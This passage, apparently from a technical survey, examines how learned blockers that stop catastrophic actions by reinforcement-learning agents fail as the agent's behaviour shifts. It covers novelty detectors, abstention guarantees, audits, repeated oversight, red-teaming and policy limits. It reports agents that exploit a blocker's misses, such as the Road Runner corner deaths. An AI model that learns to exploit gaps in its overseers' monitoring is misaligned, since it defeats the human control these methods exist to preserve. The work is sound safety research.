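The simplest detector calls the human when the classifier's output is close to neither 0 nor 1. But this measures doubt about the label rather than novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates the two. A familiar but ambiguous picture can also trigger a call, because it gives an uncertain output. A further problem is that a blocker's normal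 output is "almost certainly safe". If its output for very strange states drifts to a constant of 0.6%, as the Pong blocker's might, the detector can't distinguish those states from routine safe frames.

*When to ASK* (2026) uses a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, obtained by running the agent's network several times with random units switched off. When the total uncertainty passes a threshold, a language model chooses the action instead. The total includes uncertainty from lack of experience and uncertainty from inherently ambiguous situations, but only the first indicates novelty.

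An ensemble detector trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their outputs differ. If the data fit more than one rule, the networks may learn different ones. In the earlier Road Runner illustration, some might learn the broad rule and others the narrow one that applies only at road height. They would then disagree about the corner, and the detector would call the human. If they all learned the narrow rule, they would agree on the wrong answer and the detector would not call. In CoinRun, disagreement between agents also gave little warning more than a step ahead.

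Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Let x be the list of features that a network computes for a state, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of those features over the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions in which the training data hardly vary. Density detectors instead estimate how many training examples lie near the new state. Both work only if the features record what is new about the state. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because training had never required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

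Irrelevant features can hinder detection as well as missing ones. In larger networks trained on photographs, Li and colleagues found that ignoring irrelevant features raised the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to identify the irrelevant features, and a selection of features that improved detection on one set of pictures worsened it on others. They conclude that larger models, more data and ensembles don't fix the underlying mismatch.

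Much of this criticism concerns new classes of object, for which none of the network's labels is correct. A blocker chooses only whether to block or allow an action, and one of those choices is always correct, so failing to detect a novel state does harm only if the blocker also makes the wrong choice there.

### Results for reinforcement-learning agents

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, using an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes. In the test episodes, they introduced one of nine faults at step 166, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine or a gradual change in the physics. The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors.

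| Detector | Ranking score | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones | Delay before the first alarm (steps, at most 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a learned dynamics model | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of the last few steps | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |

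The ranking score is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal step from the same point in an episode. The delay depends on a separate threshold, which the researchers set in advance from normal data.

No detector was best for every fault. Even with one of the two best, a human who wanted to see 95% of the faulty steps would have to watch 38% of the normal ones as well, and would still miss the other 5%, which Saunders and colleagues' condition does not allow. Mild faults were also harder to detect, which matters for a policy that improves in small steps. For one change to the physics, the best detector's false alarms rose from 17% to 70% of normal steps as the change became weaker.

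The faults in this test were external, and the policy stayed fixed. When a policy improves, the physics stays the same, so the dynamics model's lead may not carry over. That detector compares the predicted next state with the actual one, so it can raise an alarm only after the action has taken effect. If it has learned the physics well, it may not raise an alarm in a new state. Density and ensemble disagreement are closer to what a blocker needs, but they scored lower in this test.

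*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a detector that also learns which transitions are normal. The detector uses conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds from held-out examples, to guarantee a true-positive rate. The paper reports up to 17% better detection than earlier methods. Conformal guarantees normally require new cases to come from the same source as the held-out examples, and nobody has such examples from a later policy at handover.

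*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested rules for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. A "novice" agent that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones, and at every step a rule decided whether the novice or the expert would act. The paper compared more than 2,600 such rules, produced by 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and the rules performed substantially worse than the best possible ones. The score was reward minus a penalty for using the expert, so the results don't show how many catastrophes each rule would miss.

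The expert was not available during training, so Danesh and colleagues chose between rules by having the trained novice stand in for the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy stand in for the novice. A HIRL developer could run a similar test by fitting the blocker and detector to the first hour of human oversight and counting how many catastrophes they would have let through in the remaining three and a half hours. The human has already labelled all of those frames. This would test only the shift within the oversight phase, but a detector that failed there would be a poor choice.

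### Errors in states that look familiar

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a blocker's errors, because they occur in familiar states. Wrong labels, like those in the Road Runner data, are one cause. If a fatal move is labeled "allowed" in the training data, a detector will treat similar moves as familiar. A detector might well have called the human the first time the bird waited in the corner where it died, though nobody has tried this. If wrong labels also caused errors in more ordinary places, the detector would not have called the human for those.

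An unfamiliar state can also look familiar because the detector receives too little information. If it receives the same single frame as the blocker, it can't detect that a car is moving faster than the early agent ever drove. Giving the detector several consecutive frames would help with speed, but someone would first have to realise that speed matters.

### When detection cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to detect novel ones. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as its training sample grows, for every combination of familiar and novel distributions in some class.

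They first prove that detection is generally not learnable if the two distributions may overlap. Let α be the share of novel inputs, and R_in and R_out the error on familiar and novel inputs. The overall error is

(1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

If the same picture can come from either source, it is better to call it familiar when α is small and novel when α is large. The training data contain no novel inputs, so they carry no information about α.

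A developer can avoid the overlap by counting a state-action pair as novel only if the early policy never produces it. But Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable without overlap, because a finite sample is compatible with many boundaries. For standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this general setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The Atari blocker technically meets this condition, but its screen has 25,200 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible screens has more than 60,000 digits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to ranking scores like those in the spacecraft test and concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

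Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection becomes learnable under a more specific assumption, namely that every novel input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example, so no novel input can pass. False alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

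Saunders and colleagues were willing to accept this kind of error, but the approach needs a lot of data. If each of n features varies over a range of 10τ, covering the space takes roughly 10ⁿ examples. The 20,000 frames in the Pong dataset would be about enough for four features but far too few for five. The developer also needs a measure of distance that puts every novel catastrophe more than τ from the training data, and the example of the dogs that looked like cats shows that a network's own features may not provide one.

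### Guarantees for a classifier that may abstain

Another approach lets the classifier decline to answer, which for a blocker would mean calling the human. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that such a classifier can have a low error rate on any later distribution, however different from the training one. They assume that the correct labelling rule never changes and belongs to a known class of rules with finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Their algorithm also needs unlabelled examples from the later distribution.

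Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier h, then searches the same class of rules for one that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Wherever the two disagree, the classifier abstains. The algorithm repeats the search until no such rule remains. In the Road Runner illustration, the broad and narrow rules agree on every supervised frame but disagree in the corner, so the classifier would abstain there if later play often included it.

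The proof rests on the fact that the correct rule is itself a candidate. It agrees with h on all the training data, so if h were still wrong on many of the new inputs it accepts, the search would have found the correct rule and continued. With n labelled early examples and n unlabelled later ones, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier misclassifies at most a 2ε* fraction of the later inputs and abstains on at most an ε* fraction of the early ones.

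With d = 10, n = 20,000 and δ = 5%, the limit on a blocker's errors is about 42%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion labelled frames, or 190 years of labelling at 0.8 seconds per frame. These are worst-case figures, and a real blocker might do much better. But the guarantee is about total error, which can be far below 0.1% even if the blocker misses every catastrophe, when catastrophes are rare.

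How often the classifier abstains depends on how far the policy has moved. Its abstention rate on later inputs is at most its rate on early inputs plus the total-variation distance between P₀ and P₁. If the distance is 0.3, the human might have to judge up to 30% of the later agent's actions, plus the few on which the classifier would have abstained anyway. If the later policy visits only new states, the classifier may abstain on everything.

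Goldwasser and colleagues show why the unlabelled examples are necessary. Almost any classifier gets some input wrong, and the later inputs may be that one input repeated many times, much as the bird kept returning to its corner. Without a sample of later inputs, a developer cannot tell which input that will be. The developer would have to collect these samples in batches after handover and recompute the abstentions for each batch. Unlabelled frames take almost no effort to collect, but the agent acts without the guarantee until the first batch is complete.

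Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further. If even the best rule in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below a constant times √η. With one wrong label in 100, errors and abstentions could therefore total around 10%.

Kalai and Kanade (2021) give an algorithm that requires less computation in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. It separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those that h labels 1. Within each group, it trains classifiers to tell later inputs from early ones, and it abstains on inputs that clearly come from the later distribution. A blocker would mainly need this for the actions it allows, because its misses are among them.

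### Asking a mentor for help

In these guarantees, a certain rate of error is acceptable. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where the total chance of catastrophe over the whole run has to come close to the mentor's. At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that input. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. The probability of getting through all T steps safely is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret is

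(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one input remains almost as good for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant.

Calling the human back in unfamiliar states is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into so many small sections that the agent never asks the mentor for help in most of them. In those sections it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes nearly certain. To rule this out, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

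The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually follows a policy chosen according to these weights. It occasionally asks for help at random, and it always asks when the current input is too far from every input where the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As T grows, the number of mistakes may rise, but the harm from each shrinks faster than the number grows, so the total harm approaches zero.

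The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions of the input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a query shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving that share requires a run 64 times as long with one dimension and about four trillion times as long with ten.

Local generalization is also demanding near a sharp boundary. In Pong, "down" can be safe one pixel above the edge of the forbidden strip and catastrophic at the edge. The payoff then falls from 1 to 0 within a pixel, so L must be at least 1 per pixel, and advice is reliable only for inputs a small fraction of a pixel apart. Without any such assumption, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible in general even for simple classes of policy. The result also measures safety relative to the mentor, so an agent nearly as safe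 as a careless mentor is still unsafe.

Unlike the agent in this model, HIRL's agent pursues reward instead of copying the mentor. A blocker could use the distance check, but the theorem would not cover an agent that chooses its own actions between queries.

### Finding misses by audit

If no alarm brings the human back, a developer can still have someone check a sample of the actions the blocker allowed to see whether it is failing. This audit is useful for harm that nobody would otherwise notice, but unnecessary where the program records every catastrophe, as a game does when a player loses a life.

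Suppose one in 100,000 allowed frames contains a missed catastrophe. A person checking random frames at 0.8 seconds each would see one every 22 hours on average. The chance of seeing none in k frames is (1 − 0.00001)ᵏ, which falls to 5% after about 300,000 frames, or 67 hours. The Road Runner death rate rose at 16 million frames, by which point a blocker with this miss rate would have let through about 160 catastrophes.

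These figures are based on a checker who recognises every catastrophe on sight. In tests of Anthropic's approval requests, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a checker would probably miss some catastrophes during 67 hours of almost entirely harmless frames.

Checking the most suspicious frames first finds misses much faster. The ranking could come from a novelty detector, from blocker outputs just below the threshold, or from a predictor trained on early failures. If the top 1% of frames contains 80% of the misses, a person checking only those frames sees one miss per 1,250 frames, or about every 17 minutes, and needs 50 minutes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

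The remaining 20% of misses look ordinary, so this audit never finds them. If the agent learned to profit from them and they became ten times as common, catastrophes would nearly triple, from 1 to 2.8 per 100,000 frames, but the person checking suspicious frames would still see a miss every 17 minutes. Checking random frames for eleven hours would turn up about one ordinary-looking miss on average, so it makes sense to reserve part of the time for a random sample.

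An audit can also look for groups of similar frames. Goldwasser and colleagues note that new inputs can each look normal but be suspicious together, and they suggest running a detector daily on the accumulated inputs. An agent that benefits from a miss tends to repeat it, and the repetition can reveal the miss. One frame of a bird in the top right corner may not stand out, but thousands of such frames in a day's play would if the early agent hardly ever went there.

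## Retraining the blocker and widening its data

To repair the blocker after finding a miss, developers can retrain it on later play, give more weight to the old frames that resemble later play, or label dangerous states before the agent reaches them. They can also slow changes to the agent's policy so that the blocker's data stay relevant for longer.

### Repeated oversight phases

Saunders and colleagues suggest using several phases of human oversight instead of one, so that the human can supply new labels as the agent's states begin to shift. This closely resembles DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed for programs that imitate an expert. It has four steps when applied to a blocker.

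1. A human oversees the untrained agent, and the developer trains a first blocker on the human's decisions.
2. The agent trains for a while with that blocker in place.
3. The human labels the state-action pairs that the agent now produces.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new blocker on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

The old labels stay in the collection because agents sometimes return to old mistakes, as the Pong agent did.

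Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A program trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the program drove one lap per round and the human supplied the correct steering for each image. The program almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds added examples of getting free to the training data.

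The theoretical gain is similar. In an episode of T steps, DAgger reduces the extra cost from T²ε for simple copying to about uTε plus a constant. Here u is again the most that one mistake can add, and the ε in uTε is the error of the best single classifier on the data from all rounds. With T = 1,000, an error rate of one in 10,000 and u = 1, T²ε is 100 and uTε is 0.1. The proof needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

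Part of the proof carries over to a blocker. Let ℓᵢ(b) be the average loss of blocker b on the pairs from round i, and bᵢ the blocker in use during that round. After N rounds,

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(bᵢ) ≤ min over b of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(b) + γ_N,

where γ_N shrinks toward zero as N grows. The average loss of the blockers in use therefore approaches that of the best fixed blocker in hindsight. This holds however the pairs change between rounds, so it allows for an agent that keeps learning. However, it assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. DAgger also ends by choosing the best policy from all the rounds and keeping it. A blocker's developer can't safely do the same, because the agent may go on changing after the last round.

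### Low stakes and high stakes

DAgger's guarantee applies to the average over rounds. An average miss rate of 1% over 20 equal rounds could mean a miss rate of 20% in one round and 0% in the others. The bad round is likely to be the one where the agent discovers something new. A bad round does no harm in the kart game, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when such a guarantee is good enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. These periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. Distribution shift is then tolerable because, although the system may do badly for a while after its inputs change, retraining corrects it before the total loss becomes large.

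Christiano also gives a formal version. Let D be the largest difference that one decision can make, and k the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than a constant times

D × k × √T

compared with a system that always does what its developers want. Suppose that D is one catastrophe, the constant is 1, and the blocker learns from every decision at once, so that k = 1. Over 100 million decisions, the goal would still allow 10,000 catastrophes. That is one in 10,000 decisions, which would be excellent for a spam filter. If the developer retrains only once every million decisions, the permitted loss exceeds the number of decisions and the goal means nothing.

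A blocker's task is high-stakes by definition, because a catastrophic action is unacceptable even once. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the high-stakes regime as one where the worst case matters more than the average. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with the distinction between high and low stakes. In practice, some blockers may be low-stakes. If a coding agent's worst mistake is deleting files that have a backup, retraining after each mistake is a reasonable plan.

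A human who labels later play can also block it, as in HIRL's first phase, so that the blocker's misses become training examples without causing harm. But this prevents harm only while the human is watching. If a human labeled 20,000 frames out of every million during the 16 million frames before the Road Runner blocker failed, the work would take 16 sessions and about 71 hours, and it would cover 2% of the frames. An agent that discovered an exploit at a random moment between sessions would have half a million frames on average before the human returned. At the failed blocker's average rate of 0.002 deaths per frame, it would die about 1,000 times in that interval. To prevent all of these deaths, the human would have to watch constantly, which HIRL was designed to avoid.

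Blocking also removes part of what makes DAgger work. DAgger's later rounds improved the Mario-playing program because the program had made mistakes and the expert could label the positions that followed. Safe relabelling leaves out such positions, so it corrects for the agent's changing play but not for the states that the blocker's own errors would produce.

### Overseers that keep learning

*UniIntervene++* gives some evidence that an overseer benefits from learning alongside the policy. A robot arm learned five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, while a learned scheduler decided when the robot's own policy should act and when one of two automatic helpers should take over. The system reached an average success rate of 89.67% with a human intervention rate of 0.77%. An earlier system, whose intervention rules stayed fixed during the robot's training, reached 83.67%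 with an intervention rate of 18.84%. The two systems also used different helpers, so the whole gap can't be attributed to continued learning. The experiment also didn't measure how often the overseer failed to intervene when it should have.

The scheduler stays up to date partly by testing the policy. It regularly withholds automatic help for a short period and lengthens that period after the policy does well several times in a row. A blocker could run a similar test by letting doubtful actions through to see what happens, but this is acceptable only with a human ready to stop them.

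A reliable backup policy can reduce the need for a human. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), the overseer compares each proposed action with the backup's and hands control to the backup when the proposed action looks riskier. The developer may refine this rule with the data from each round. If the rule meets certain conditions and the learning algorithm comes within ε of the best result, the final policy's chance of harm exceeds the backup's by at most ε.

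Caution has a price here. The final policy can fall short of the best one by

2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the probability that the rule would at some point override the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and P = 1%, the first term is 2, out of a maximum total reward of 100. The larger difficulty is finding a backup that stays safe in new places, as "up" does in Pong but braking may not on a motorway.

### Reweighting the old frames

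Labeling new frames takes human time, so a developer might first try reweighting the old ones, giving each a weight w equal to its density ratio. Estimating the ratio requires frames from the later policy, but these don't need labels.

The cost is a loss of precision, because a few frames can end up with most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

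which is roughly the number of equally weighted frames that would give an equally precise average.

Suppose that the blocker's training set has 20,000 frames and only 20 of them come from a region where the new policy spends half its time. The region's share has risen from 0.1% to 50%, so each of its 20 frames receives a weight of 500. The other 19,980 frames receive a weight of about 0.5 each. The weights add up to 20,000, and their squares to about 5 million, so

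n_eff = 20,000² / 5,005,000 ≈ 80.

A dataset of 20,000 frames is now worth about 80. The result depends almost entirely on how many frames the region has.

| Labelled frames in the region | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 7,200 |
| 200 | 50 | 792 |
| 20 | 500 | 80 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 8 |
| 0 | none | 20,000 (misleading) |

In the last row, every remaining frame has the same weight of 0.5, so the formula gives a perfect score even though the data have no frames from the states where the new policy spends half its time. Reweighting can't make up for those missing frames. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and a program that rescales them to average 1 would hide it.

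Even 20 frames from the region may mislead the blocker. If catastrophes are as common there as in the Pong data, one in 166 frames, there is an 89% chance that none of the 20 shows one. Reweighting would then give each of these safe examples about 1,000 times as much influence as a frame from elsewhere, and the blocker might learn that the whole region is safe.

The weights may have no effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of class weights faded once a network fitted its training data, and Ackermann and colleagues flattened their density ratios until they were almost equal. For a blocker, the ratio is probably more useful for choosing what the human should label next than for weighting the data. In the example, labelling 180 more frames from the region would take less than two and a half minutes at 0.8 seconds each and raise the effective sample size from 80 to about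 790.

### Showing the blocker danger in advance

Both of these remedies can be applied only after the agent reaches a new region. A developer can instead try to include states from that region in the training data before the handover.

One way to widen the blocker's training data is to employ a red team, a group of people who construct dangerous situations that the blocker is likely to misjudge. For a self-driving car, they might use a closed track or a realistic simulator. The developer adds the blocker's failures to its training data, and the team then tries to make the new version fail. Ziegler and colleagues propose this kind of adversarial training for high-stakes tasks in general. It can supply examples of a catastrophe months before the agent could reach it. Saunders and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which an agent explores aggressively early on, or first trains in a simulation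 to seek out catastrophes. Either would reduce the human's labelling time.

Red-team examples would also make the blocker more cautious by default. Adding 2,000 catastrophes to the Pong data would raise the share of catastrophes from 0.6% to 9.6%, and the blocker's output for very strange states would probably rise too. But if every simulated frame is dangerous and most real ones are safe, the blocker may learn to recognise the simulator's graphics instead of the danger, so the team also needs to supply safe simulated frames.

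A red team can build only the situations it thinks of. The researchers who ran the Road Runner experiment noticed the top right corner after watching the agent die there. If a program generates the situations, they may include some that people overlook.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe such a program, called ReQueST. It first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then uses the model to invent trajectories (sequences of states and actions) for a person to label. It looks for four kinds:

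- trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree,
- trajectories that the reward model rates very highly, which may expose errors that an agent could exploit,
- trajectories that it rates very badly, which add examples of danger,
- trajectories unlike any that the person has labelled.

For each kind, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how well τ fits the description and p(τ) is how plausible the learned environment model considers it. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic. A small λ allows stranger ones, which may be more informative but may also make no sense to the person.

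The clearest test reproduced the blocker's problem on a small scale, using a square with a trap in one corner. During training the agent started in the opposite corner and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started close to the trap. ReQueST, which used labels on invented states, produced a reward model that recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which labelled only states that an agent had visited, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

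The test conditions favoured the method, though. A program supplied the labels in place of a person. A state was just a position in the square, so the search could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap, and it needed to be able to do so in this task. In a separate test with handwritten digits, the learner's environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the learner then had to recognise 0 to 4. But the model that generated the pictures had trained on all ten digits, and a generator can produce examples from a region unfamiliar to the learner much more easily if it has already seen that region.

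*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, mostly safely, and produced about 10 million frames for the environment model. Rating short clips generated by the model then took 10 hours in total, with one contractor working in each round.

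The resulting agent caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Contractors' mistakes caused all of ReQueST's falls during training, and removing the recordings of those falls from the data did not noticeably change the final agent's safety. The model could therefore support safe behaviour without having seen a fall. However, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

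Human exploration has an advantage over an agent's early play because a person can reach the second level of a game on the first day. It is also faster than HIRL's oversight, since labelling 10 million frames at 0.8 seconds each would take about 2,200 hours. But people may not visit all the states that an agent does. A contractor might never take the bird to the top of the screen and wait there, so the model might be inaccurate there.

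Rahtz and colleagues list other conditions. People must be able to recognise danger and explore safely, which few can do in a helicopter. It also helps if there are states in which harm is close but hasn't happened, so that the agent can learn from ratings to avoid the harm. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has almost no such states, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

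### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can also restrict the agent instead of changing the blocker's data. If the policy changes only a little between updates to the blocker, the bound on the blocker's extra error stays small, and the human has time to label new states before they become common.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts how far a policy's parameters can move, with a proof of safety. The developer starts with a safe policy and lists every state in which some action could lead directly to harm. A verification method then finds a range around each parameter of the policy network, such that the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state for any combination of values within the ranges. After each learning step, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

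The test used a small grid representing a frozen lake, which an agent must cross without falling into holes. The agent learned one layout and then trained on another. The table gives averages over ten runs after this second round. The middle method in the table discourages changes to important parameters but sets no hard limit.

| | Dangerous states of the first layout where the agent chose safely | Safe episodes on the first layout | Success on the new layout |
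|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changes | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Here the restriction did not reduce final success, though on an 8-by-8 grid the agent did somewhat worse on the new layout. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the permitted ranges contain a good policy for the new task.

The proof covers only the original task and requires a finite list of states with known unsafe actions. A developer who had such a list for every later state could block those actions directly, without a learned blocker. With HIRL's data, the list would contain only the frames that the human had labelled. Forgetting old penalties caused most of the attempted catastrophes in Pong, and the guarantee might prevent this for the labelled frames, but it would not extend to new ones. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred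 action, whereas the A3C agents chose at random.

Anisimov and colleagues also describe SPoRt, which caps the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Its guarantee weakens as episodes get longer, because a cap of c on each action lets an episode of T steps, and any catastrophe within it, become up to cᵀ times as likely.

This forces the developer to choose between safety and speed. Suppose the developer reapplies the cap each round, and a human labels 20,000 frames (about 4.4 hours) before the next round. The agent needs to raise the probability of a useful turn from 25% to 84%.

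| Largest increase in an action's probability per round | Largest growth in the probability of a 1,000-step episode | Rounds needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7-fold | 1,213 | 5,400 hours |
| 1% | 21,000-fold | 122 | 540 hours |
| 10% | more than 10⁴¹-fold | 13 | 58 hours |

These are worst cases. If reaching a dangerous ledge depends on only ten turns, a 10% cap lets the probability of reaching it grow 2.6-fold per round. In principle, that is slow enough to notice, since the human has more chances to look. But 20,000 frames contain only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the human sees no visits to the ledge in those episodes, the policy could still be reaching it in up to 14% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

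Pronovost and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a softer limit, a penalty for leaving an earlier policy. If training minimises interventions plus this penalty, the best solution causes no more interventions than the earlier policy did. The guarantee is useful when a human decides when to intervene, but catastrophes that a blocker misses do not count as interventions, so an agent that exploits these misses can still satisfy it.

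### Using the remedies together

Each remedy leaves a different gap in coverage, and another remedy can often narrow it.

| Remedy | Gap that remains | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated oversight | States reached between sessions, and states that follow a miss | Alarms for unfamiliar states, and invented examples of what follows a miss |
| Reweighting | Any region without labelled frames | New labels from that region |
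| Red-team and invented examples | Dangers that nobody imagined and the environment model cannot produce | Labels from the agent's later play |
| Limits on the policy | Unlabelled dangers within the permitted range | A labelling session before each extension of the range |

A developer could first have skilled people explore the environment, then train the first blocker on their recordings, red-team examples and early play. The agent would then learn within a limit. Each time the developer wanted to extend that limit, a human would first oversee the agent, label the frames with the highest density ratios along with a random sample, and retrain the blocker on all the data collected so far. Between these oversight sessions, an alarm for unfamiliar states would stop the agent until the human returned.

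Ackermann and colleagues combined retraining, reweighting and a limit on the policy in their work on reward models. They measured average quality, so their result doesn't show whether the same combination would prevent rare catastrophes.

In Road Runner, reweighting would not have helped if the early frames did not include the corner, and a red team would have had to think of the corner. A limit on the policy would have delayed the exploit. Without an alarm for unfamiliar states, repeated oversight would have corrected the blocker only after the agent had died in the corner, unless the first visit happened to fall in the 2% of frames the human was watching.
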